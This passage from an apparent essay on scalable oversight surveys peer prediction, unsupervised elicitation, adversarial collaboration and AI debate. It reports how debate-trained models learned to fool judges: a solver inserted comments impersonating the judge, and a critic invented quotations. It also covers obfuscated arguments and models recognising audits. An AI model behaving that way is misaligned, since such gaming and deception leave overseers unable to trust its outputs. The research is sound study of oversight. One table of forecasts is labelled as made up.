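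Peer prediction has the same weakness. In the earlier example about flawed papers, copies that all missed a flaw would score 0.006 when paired with one another. A reviewer who found the flaw and was paired with a copy would score a much worse 0.13. This can happen without the copies lying or coordinating.

A partial remedy is to measure how often the models agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts the surprisingly popular rule to language models by estimating how likely each model is to give a certain answer, given another model's answer. It then compares the actual votes with the number these estimates imply. In a panel of nine identical copies and one different model, its formula gives the nine copies together exactly as much influence as a single copy would have. But the method can't help if models from every developer make the same mistake, and language models' errors are often strongly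 correlated.

The number of developers also limits the size of the panel. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) combined marks from three models by different developers. Three models are too few for the standard rule, which compares predicted votes with actual ones, so the study averaged the models' predictions and chose the mark predicted to be most likely on average. The paper treats those results as exploratory.

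### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to score and train language models. A model called the expert estimates how likely participant T is to give a certain answer, first without help and then after seeing participant S's answer. S's score is

ln P(T's answer | S's answer) − ln P(T's answer).

For example, if S's answer raises the probability from 10% to 30%, S scores ln 3, or about 1.1. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can help the expert predict other people's correct answers and their likely mistakes.

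The experimenters used 37,079 questions with known answers from 85 subjects, but didn't use those answers in the scoring. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet this method worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

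Surprisingly, weak experts were often better than strong ones at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can predict T's answer without help, while a weak one has to rely on S, so S's honesty has more effect on the weak expert's prediction. This is encouraging because people may one day be much weaker than the systems they supervise.

Other results are less encouraging. The correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct was 0.19 with an expert of 500 million parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations are always low when one of the measures can only be right or wrong, but that doesn't explain a negative one. When they compared average scores with average accuracy instead, the correlation was 0.82 in biology,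 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method generally worked better in science and mathematics than in other subjects.

The results also depended on how many participants were deceptive. In one test with four participants, the method penalised deception when only one was deceptive but rewarded it when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, the method favoured honesty even when two of the four were deceptive, and gave mixed results with three. The theory covers only a participant who deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as an open problem. They recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, so a lab would still have to decide whether those questions resemble the ones it cares about.

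### Training a model on its own consistent answers

A single model can also be scored on whether its answers fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. The model labels many statements as true or false, and the method gives the whole set of labels, D, a score of

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D).

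P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Without I(D), the model could get a high score by labelling every statement true. The search starts with eight random labels, then adds or changes labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. The experimenters then train the model on the finished labels.

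They knew the correct answers to their main test questions but didn't use them in this process. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of models trained on the correct labels.

| Task | Trained on the model's own labels | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% |

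People scored only about 60% on the blog posts, so the method can bring out abilities that human labels would miss. Wen and colleagues thought the results were too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment with a file that contained no correct labels, and a co-author separately replicated it with another model.

They also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet this way. On average it did about as well as a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. This result is weaker evidence because there was no set of correct answers and the scores came from another Claude model.

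The method can find only a concept that is already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. It would be worse if a different concept, such as what most experts believe, were more prominent in the model than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested this kind of problem with datasets that contained a prominent feature unrelated to truth. All the methods it studied did worse on these datasets, and combining several predictors helped only partly. The methods were also often overconfident on questions about values, which may have no correct answer.

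*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why consistency often works. Many sets of labels can fit a small amount of evidence, and choosing the set to which a pretrained model assigns the highest probability helps avoid overfitting. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best guide available because it has learned from so much text. This argument is good where the text is mostly right, but a model trained only on text from before 2002 would probably have given a high consistency score to the claim that hormones protect women's hearts.

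## Adversarial collaboration: rivals designing the test together

People whose beliefs all fit together have little reason to doubt them. A rival who believes the opposite will look harder for mistakes, but scientists who disagree usually work apart. Each side runs experiments that suit its own theory, and the two sides trade criticisms in print. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) reports that Daniel Kahneman lamented in 2003 how bitter and unproductive such exchanges often are. He recommended adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and state beforehand what each expects. Unlike AI systems that argue before a judge, the rivals have to agree on an experiment.

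Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman published a protocol in 2001, after trying the method themselves. Later projects vary in the details, but the full procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The rivals find a question to which they expect different answers.
2. They choose a neutral arbiter whom both trust. The arbiter settles disputes about the design and keeps the data.
3. Each side writes down its predictions and says which results would change its mind.
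4. The two sides agree on how to read each possible result, including those that one of them would find awkward.
5. They run the study together, or neutral researchers run it for them.
6. They publish one paper whatever happens, with separate discussions where they still disagree.

Under the 2001 protocol, the rivals should also assume that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side can propose a follow-up. If one side refuses to continue, the arbiter can publish with the other side.

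### Two early disputes

In the 1980s Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. Erez had found that they do, while Latham had found that goals set by a manager worked just as well if they were equally difficult. Edwin Locke, a friend of both, mediated. The three compared the two sets of procedures in detail, listed the differences that might explain the conflicting results, and tested them in four experiments, published in 1988.

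Latham and Erez had found different things mostly because their experimenters assigned goals differently. Latham's explained the reasons for a goal, while Erez's just told people what to do. When people heard a reason, assigned goals worked about as well as jointly set ones. Neither researcher would have discovered the cause of the difference by repeating their own experiment.

The 2001 study was less conclusive. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a politically active woman called Linda to people and found that most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought people would stop making this mistake if researchers asked how many out of a hundred such women were bank tellers, and how many were "bank tellers and feminists". He also thought some people took that phrase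 to mean everyone in either group, so he proposed two clearer wordings. Kahneman expected only one of them to prevent the mistake.

With Mellers as arbiter, they found that asking for numbers didn't by itself remove the mistake, whatever the wording. When they also removed the unrelated items from the list of options, the mistake disappeared with both of Hertwig's wordings. The rivals agreed on how people answered this particular questionnaire, but they interpreted the results differently and didn't settle how people reason about probability.

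### Severe tests

Philosopher of science Deborah Mayo's account of evidence helps explain why a rival is useful. She argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning that the data fit the claim and the test would very probably have given a worse fit if the claim were false. A silent smoke alarm, for example, is good evidence that there is no fire only if it would have gone off in a fire.

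Researchers can make a test less severe without meaning to. Suppose a theory is false, but each of five measurements has an independent 10% chance of seeming to support it. If the theory's author may report whichever measurement looks best, the theory will pass 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of the time. If she has to choose one measurement beforehand, the theory will pass only 10% of the time.

A researcher could commit to a test in advance without a rival by registering her plan. But she might register a test that her theory would pass even if it were wrong, perhaps because she hasn't thought of another explanation for the result she expects. A rival probably has thought of one, since he believes it, and he can insist on a design that tells the two explanations apart. She will also find it harder to dismiss the test afterwards, because she agreed to it with him.

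A test's severity doesn't depend on how plausible the claim seemed beforehand, so rivals can agree that a test is hard to pass by luck even when they strongly disagree about whether the theory will pass it.

### Two theories of consciousness

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most ambitious adversarial collaborations so far. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this broadcast. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its proponents think the relevant network is mainly towards the back of the brain. Earlier support for either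 theory had depended heavily on which methods researchers chose.

Nobody could test the mathematical core of either theory directly, so the rivals tested each theory's predictions about where and when brain activity should occur. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Brain scanners measured blood flow in 120 of them and magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their brains. The three methods have different weaknesses, so it would be harder to blame a failed prediction on the equipment.

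The two sides registered three sets of predictions, with criteria for passing and failing. For the scanner data, the team tuned its analysis on a third of the participants and ran the final tests on the rest.

| Question | Global workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Expected at the front. Activity there revealed the type of image but not which face or object it was, and gave little sign of which way it faced | Expected at the back, with nothing added by the front. This held |
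| What happens while the image stays on screen? | Expected bursts at the front when an image appears and when it disappears. Only the first occurred | Expected activity at the back for as long as the image lasts. This passed, though information about which way a face pointed soon faded |
| Which areas act together? | Expected a brief link between visual areas and the front. It was missing on the agreed measure but present on another | Expected a lasting link between areas at the back. The links were brief |

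The missing burst was the most serious failure for workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern, although 123 of them responded when an image appeared. The same analysis did find the pattern in ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect such bursts, which makes this a fairly severe test in Mayo's terms.

The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of a lasting link at the back of the brain. This test was less severe because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas it concerned, compared with 472 at the front. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge the problem but still consider theirs the best test of the prediction so far.

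The criteria were also lenient, since a theory could often pass if its prediction held for any one type of image. This makes the successes less impressive and the failures harder to excuse.

Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory took the results as evidence that consciousness depends on the back of the brain, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace proponents published their own interpretation. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen that theorists could keep a theory's mathematical core and change its claims about the brain. The team gave no overall verdict and left readers to weigh the evidence.

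Other researchers objected to the choice of predictions. In September 2023, a few months after the team first presented its results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the experiment had tested claims with little logical connection to the theory's core. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another adversarial collaboration, explains how this can happen. Each theory has to make a prediction about the same experiment, so the rivals may settle on something peripheral to all the theories, and some theories may need extra assumptions to predict anything. A theorist can give up such a prediction with little damage to the theory.

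The project was also slow. The team's history, which ARC-COGITATE published under the same title as the paper, begins with a meeting in Seattle in March 2018, seven years before the paper came out. Keeping the rivals away from the data was hard too. The plan was for neutral teams to do all the research, but Melanie Boly, one of three named proponents of integrated information theory, led one of the three sites that recorded from electrodes. Other people analysed the recordings, so this probably mattered little.

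The study still gave both sides specific failures to explain, which thirty years of separate experiments had mostly not done. It has also led to more tests. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, as they describe in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

### What the rivals say afterwards

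Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked participants in adversarial collaborations what they thought of the projects. They contacted 87 researchers from 18 projects and heard from 29, who came from 13 projects.

Most respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because agreeing on methods took so long. When asked about conflict, they most often said there had been none. Most thought their paper was better than their usual work, and nobody thought it was worse. Twenty-seven said they would collaborate this way again, nine of them only under certain conditions.

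About 34% said that they or their rival had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. The changes people reported were usually small. These people often concluded that each theory held under different conditions, as Latham and Erez had. Nobody said that the results fitted the other side's view better than their own, and five people complained that their rival hadn't moved far enough. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted a thorough defeat.

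The truth may often lie between the two theories, in which case researchers are right to change their minds only slightly. One arbiter of several projects said that the results so far had not justified a complete change of mind. But when both sides claim that the evidence favours them, usually at least one is wrong, so some of these researchers were probably interpreting the results in their own favour.

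The survey may also make the method look better than it is. None of the respondents had abandoned a project, and people with bad experiences may have been less willing to answer. If none of the 58 people who didn't reply had seen anyone change their mind, the share reporting a change would fall from 34% to 11%. Researchers who suspect that their theory is weak may also refuse to collaborate. Isch and colleagues suggest inviting less prominent supporters of a theory when its main proponents decline.

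The respondents advised choosing rivals who are willing to learn, putting the agreement in writing, and including junior researchers, who are often less attached to either theory. Arbiters had to keep the work moving as well as settle arguments. One arbiter hid the experimental conditions from herself while she analysed the data, so that she couldn't favour either side.

Several participants said the experience made them more sceptical of behavioural science, because they had seen how easily a team with no opponent could design a study to support its own view. Even if the method doesn't produce a winner, this may be one of its more useful effects.

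### Rivals on AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk, following up on disagreements in its earlier tournament. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to each other. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The other eleven were concerned about the risk, and all were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

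| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in most economically relevant fields arrives by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

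The concerned group moved more in absolute terms, but many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons the gap stayed so wide. The first was that participants hadn't tried hard enough or hadn't understood each other. They found moderate evidence against this, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

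The second was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. To test this, participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the long-term risk. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But even one of the best cruxes would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. So most of the disagreement wasn't about what these questions would reveal by 2030.

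Different long-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century and could eventually go badly. The sceptics expected everything after its arrival to take much longer, and they doubted that AI would find it easy to kill everyone.

The last explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group also put more weight on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. One reader replied that this difference may be specific to the question of AI risk, because history contains no AI catastrophe and anyone who expects one has to rely more on theory.

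The size of the gap also helps explain why no single crux could close it. A probability of 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 830, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. A sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't to move from the first to the second, and few test results are that decisive.

Weaker evidence could widen the gap. Suppose both groups agreed that a certain finding was three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to 0.36% and the concerned group's from 20% to 43%. Both groups would have interpreted the evidence in the same way, but their estimates would be about 43 percentage points apart instead of 20.

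So the lack of convergence isn't good evidence that the participants were unreasonable, but it does suggest that rivals should choose a narrower question than whether AI will destroy humanity. They could agree on how much more likely a particular test result is under one view than under the other, even if they disagree on the final probability.

### Language models as assistants

Adversarial collaborations are rare partly because they take so much effort. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to do some of the early work for one about how people estimate the share of minority faces in a group. People tend to guess too high. In experiments described in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, 45% of the faces were of Black Americans and the average estimate was over 50%. The two camps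 disagreed about whether people overestimate even more when the minority in the pictures is also a minority in their own community.

The models extracted and organised each camp's claims, identified the central disagreements and proposed initial experiments. The researchers then refined these proposals into two experiments and registered them. They varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities separately, so they could tell the two effects apart. People overestimated more when the minority in the pictures was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

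This is encouraging because the models took on work that often stops rivals from getting started. But Mellers and colleagues didn't compare the project with one that had no AI help, so we can't tell whether the models affected the outcome. The camps might have converged just as much after the same experiments without AI help, since the question was narrow and the answer fairly clear. Mellers and colleagues also suggest that an AI tool can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. That is useful only if the tool is impartial, which the study didn't test.

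Rivals have some reason to be cautious about letting models draft their tests. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. None of the models spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (a claim that there is no effect), though people did so more freely. In many disputes, one side's position is that the effect doesn't exist. A model that rarely proposes null hypotheses might design a test that favors the other side, so each camp should check the draft.

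Replication Index's blog post *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) argues that these projects don't overcome researchers' biases and tend to end in a call for more research. It suggests a larger role for AI, which could help to declare a winner. This might work where the rivals have already agreed on how to read each result, since the AI would only have to apply their rules, but it is riskier where they haven't. Evans also found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with expert judgement about research ideas. In a dispute about whether AI is safe, at least one side would have good reason to reject an AI as the arbiter.

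### What alignment researchers could gain

Alignment researchers often disagree about what would count as evidence. For example, a researcher worried about deceptive AI builds a situation in which a model deceives people. A critic replies that the situation was contrived and that the model was just following cues. The researcher builds another, and the critic finds something artificial about that too. When a model passes an audit, researchers similarly disagree about whether it behaves well or has learned to recognise audits.

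An adversarial collaboration would require the critic to say beforehand which demonstration he would accept, and to help design it. The AI-risk project suggests that this could work for some people. The sceptics were typically unmoved by theoretical arguments but said that they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. But the two groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. A test that was very informative for one group might therefore give the other little information, and the rivals should check whether it would inform both before they spend money on it.

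A seven-year project like the consciousness study would be too slow to help decide whether to release a model next month. But most of those seven years went on human participants, a pandemic and peer review, and experiments on models are much faster. Rivals could also agree on a test and rerun it on each new model, so they would go through the slow negotiation only once.

Rivals can still share a mistaken assumption, as the group selection theorists did. Readers may then trust the result more than they should, because the rivals agreed on the test.

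### An illustration: can copies of an agent catch its mistakes?

Leike and Pfau disagree about a question that seems narrow enough for a joint test. Leike would have agents replicate interesting findings many times, but Pfau objects that similar models will repeat one another's mistakes. The following design is an illustration, and neither has proposed it or made the predictions it attributes to them.

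The arbiter collects alignment experiments that people finished after an agent's training cutoff and that other groups have since confirmed. The agent gets each question without the answer, designs its own study and writes a report. The arbiter continues until it has 60 reports with wrong conclusions and 60 with right ones. Human experts check each report marked wrong, in case the agent was right and the published result was wrong.

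Five fresh copies of the agent then try to replicate each finding. They choose their own methods and don't know which reports are wrong. A mistake counts as caught if at least three copies reject the report's conclusion. Since copies that rejected everything would catch every mistake, the result counts only if they reject no more than 6 of the 60 correct reports.

Before the test, each side says how likely it thinks each result is. Here are some made-up answers.

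| Mistakes the copies catch | Leike's side | Pfau's side | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 or more of 60 | 60% | 15% | Leike's side, by a factor of 4 |
| 19 to 41 | 30% | 35% | Neither side by much |
| 18 or fewer | 10% | 50% | Pfau's side, by a factor of 5 |

The probabilities show how much each result should change a reader's view. Ferrante and colleagues say their field urgently needs a formal way to weigh predictions against each other, and using them would be a simple start.

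The test would also be fairly hard to pass by luck. If the copies caught only half of such mistakes on average, and their successes on different reports were independent, they would catch 42 or more of the 60 only about once in 750 attempts. The 120 reports and 600 replications would cost about $160,000, assuming ten hours per study at $22 an hour, the price of the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment. The real cost would be higher, because the agent would probably produce many more correct reports than the test needs before it had made 60 mistakes.

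The arbiter could then rerun the replications with models from other developers. If those models caught many more of the mistakes, a lab could improve its checks by using several developers' models. If they missed the same mistakes, the lab would need human researchers or a different kind of evidence.

Pfau's side might still object that people have already answered all of these questions, while a safety assessment depends on some that nobody has answered. By that reasoning, a bad result would be strong evidence against relying on copies, but a good result would be only weak evidence for it. Each side should therefore write down separately how much each result would change its confidence in replication for questions without known answers. If Leike's side wrote "a lot" and Pfau's wrote "hardly at all", they would know before running the experiment that it couldn't settle their disagreement.

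## Debate between AI systems

A lab couldn't arrange an adversarial collaboration for every report its agents write, but Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a much quicker method in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and each tries to expose the weakest step in the other's argument. A judge, who may know far less than either system, decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win, hoping that true answers will be easier to defend than false ones.

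AI debaters gather no new evidence, unlike rival scientists, who agree on a test and then collect data. If the answer depends on an experiment that nobody has run, debaters can only point that out. They also don't have to agree on anything, because the judge decides. Since training rewards winning, a debater may gain from a bad argument that the judge finds convincing.

### From a large claim to one checkable step

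In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one system, Alice, has written a large change to a program and claims that it works. The other, Bob, looks for flaws.

1. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. Alice goes through the function line by line for that input and argues that the value is right.
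3. Bob picks one line, which uses a library of existing code, and says the library doesn't do what Alice claims.
4. Alice cites the library's documentation.
5. Bob replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one the program uses.

The judge looks up the version number. She can settle the dispute without understanding the rest of the program.

The judge can learn about the whole program by checking one detail only because Bob chose which detail to attack. If he loses on the best objection he could find, the rest of the program is probably sound too. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but she can watch two professionals play to the end and count the score.

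Debate can quickly reduce a huge question to a small one. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and Bob disagrees. Alice gives a separate count for each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. After about 30 halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues used a mathematical model of debate to show that, with perfect play, a judge could settle any question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should focus on learning instead, because developers also need a training process that teaches a model to find the right answers.

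### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false argument, while an opponent needs to find only one false part. Irving and colleagues present the premise as a claim to test, and it may hold for some subjects but not others.

In the prime-counting example, Bob has to work out which half of Alice's count is wrong, which takes far more effort than checking one number. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the original theory assumed that an honest debater could do an unrealistic amount of computing. With realistic limits, Alice can make an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither side can locate. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it arose spontaneously in experiments.

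Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob would have to factor the number to know which one, and there is no known way to do that quickly. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true claim and lose, although both debaters know he is right.

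Something similar could happen with research. A reviewer may be sure that a long analysis is wrong, because its conclusion contradicts a well-established result, but be unable to find the mistake. A judge who wanted the reviewer to point to a specific flaw would side with the analysis.

One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. An honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computation. But Alice has to document every part of the program in advance, so debate loses much of its efficiency.

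### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed another solution, in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each combination of these claims being true or false, which also gives a probability for each claim. Alice then picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat these steps on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses points if she didn't.

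In the example with ten ranges, Bob can give each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true while remaining certain that one of them is false. Suppose Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1, and otherwise she loses 0.9. Her expected gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0,

so she no longer benefits from hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep such gains small in general without needing much more computing than Alice.

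An honest Alice can also win, but only if she can answer every smaller claim that could come up and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ is 4. If an argument has a hundred steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

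If Alice's argument is unstable, an honest Bob can defeat it, so the method will reject some correct arguments. This is a sensible way to err when deciding whether to release a dangerous model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that people should distrust any argument that depends on combining many imprecise judgements in exactly the right way.

The guarantees may be weak in practice. An honest Alice can count on an expected reward of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. With ρ = 4 and three splits, that is 1/256 of a point, which would be a faint training signal. The limit on Bob's computing also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims at each split. The factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. These are worst-case figures, and real training could go better.

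The original proof also contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three more researchers found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as co-authors.

### Experiments with people and AI systems as judges

A judge may need help because she lacks information or because she lacks skill. Only the second case closely resembles judging new research, since a reviewer can usually read the whole report but may still miss what is wrong with it.

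In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people without relevant expertise and asked about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false belief about their topic. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

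This is decent evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it beats a single adviser. The two groups ended about nine points apart, and with fewer than a hundred people in each, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Most participants probably lacked information more than skill, since they could have looked up whether supersonic airliners ever carried passengers.

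An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that debate outperformed a single adviser by 10% overall, but debate helped people with mainstream beliefs much more than sceptics whose initial beliefs were wrong.

When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be due to chance. They also had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. So if an automated lab used copies of one model as judges, letting them discuss a debate might make their verdicts worse.

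Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges that lacked skill but not information. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker model, which saw the whole problem and solution, judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher when it heard from both a critic and the model that wrote the solution than when it heard from that model alone. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions that the judge would otherwise have accepted.

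In the other two pairs the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on debate, a developer could measure whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and whether the judge checks the critic's objections. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later account of the work that adds mathematics problems, reports that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability for debate to help. A commenter suggested that a critic from the judge's own model family might miss the same errors as the judge.

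Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further replies made no measurable difference. One good critique may therefore be nearly as useful as a debate, at least when nobody is training the debaters.

### Training models by debate

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a solution as Alice and then, as Bob, argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run where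 they trained the model on them directly.

| What supplied the reward | Best accuracy on new problems | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell as Alice learned to fool the judge |
| The weaker judge after hearing Bob | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its best |
| The correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the weaker judge and the correct answers. That gain is only two percentage points, and the steadier accuracy during training is more valuable. When Alice, the model writing the solutions, trained without her opponent Bob, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, she did so in nearly every solution. On a task without verifiable answers, developers couldn't see when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

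The judge could read Alice's full solution, so this experiment also tested a judge that lacked skill. But the judge was only a little weaker than the model it supervised. On its own, it solved about 67% of the problems, while the trained Alice solved about 75%. People overseeing a system much more capable than themselves would face a far larger gap.

Bob also learned to fool the judge. In early runs he wrote long critiques and won almost every time, so the experimenters had to limit him to 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made that judge more reliable, though both debaters began writing in capital letters and making accusations. Telling Bob to be honest had no lasting effect, because training rewarded him only when the judge voted against Alice.

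One side experiment bears on the premise that lies are easy to refute. Bob improved only slowly when rewarded, based on the correct answers, for convincing the judge of the truth, but learned to classify solutions accurately when trained to do that instead. A debater can therefore recognize a wrong solution and still struggle to show a weaker judge why it is wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much Bob, the critic, needs to train. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* describes an experiment that saves compute by imitating training. It generates many solutions and favours those the judge rates highest. On coding questions, this made the chosen solutions less accurate, and adding a critic fixed the problem. Choosing the most damaging critiques too, to imitate training Bob, made no clear difference. But Kenton and colleagues found in early runs that a critic that didn't train alongside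 Alice was no better than no critic. The best-of-N experiment covered only 28 questions and couldn't detect small effects, so both results could be right.

### Earlier experiments with hidden information

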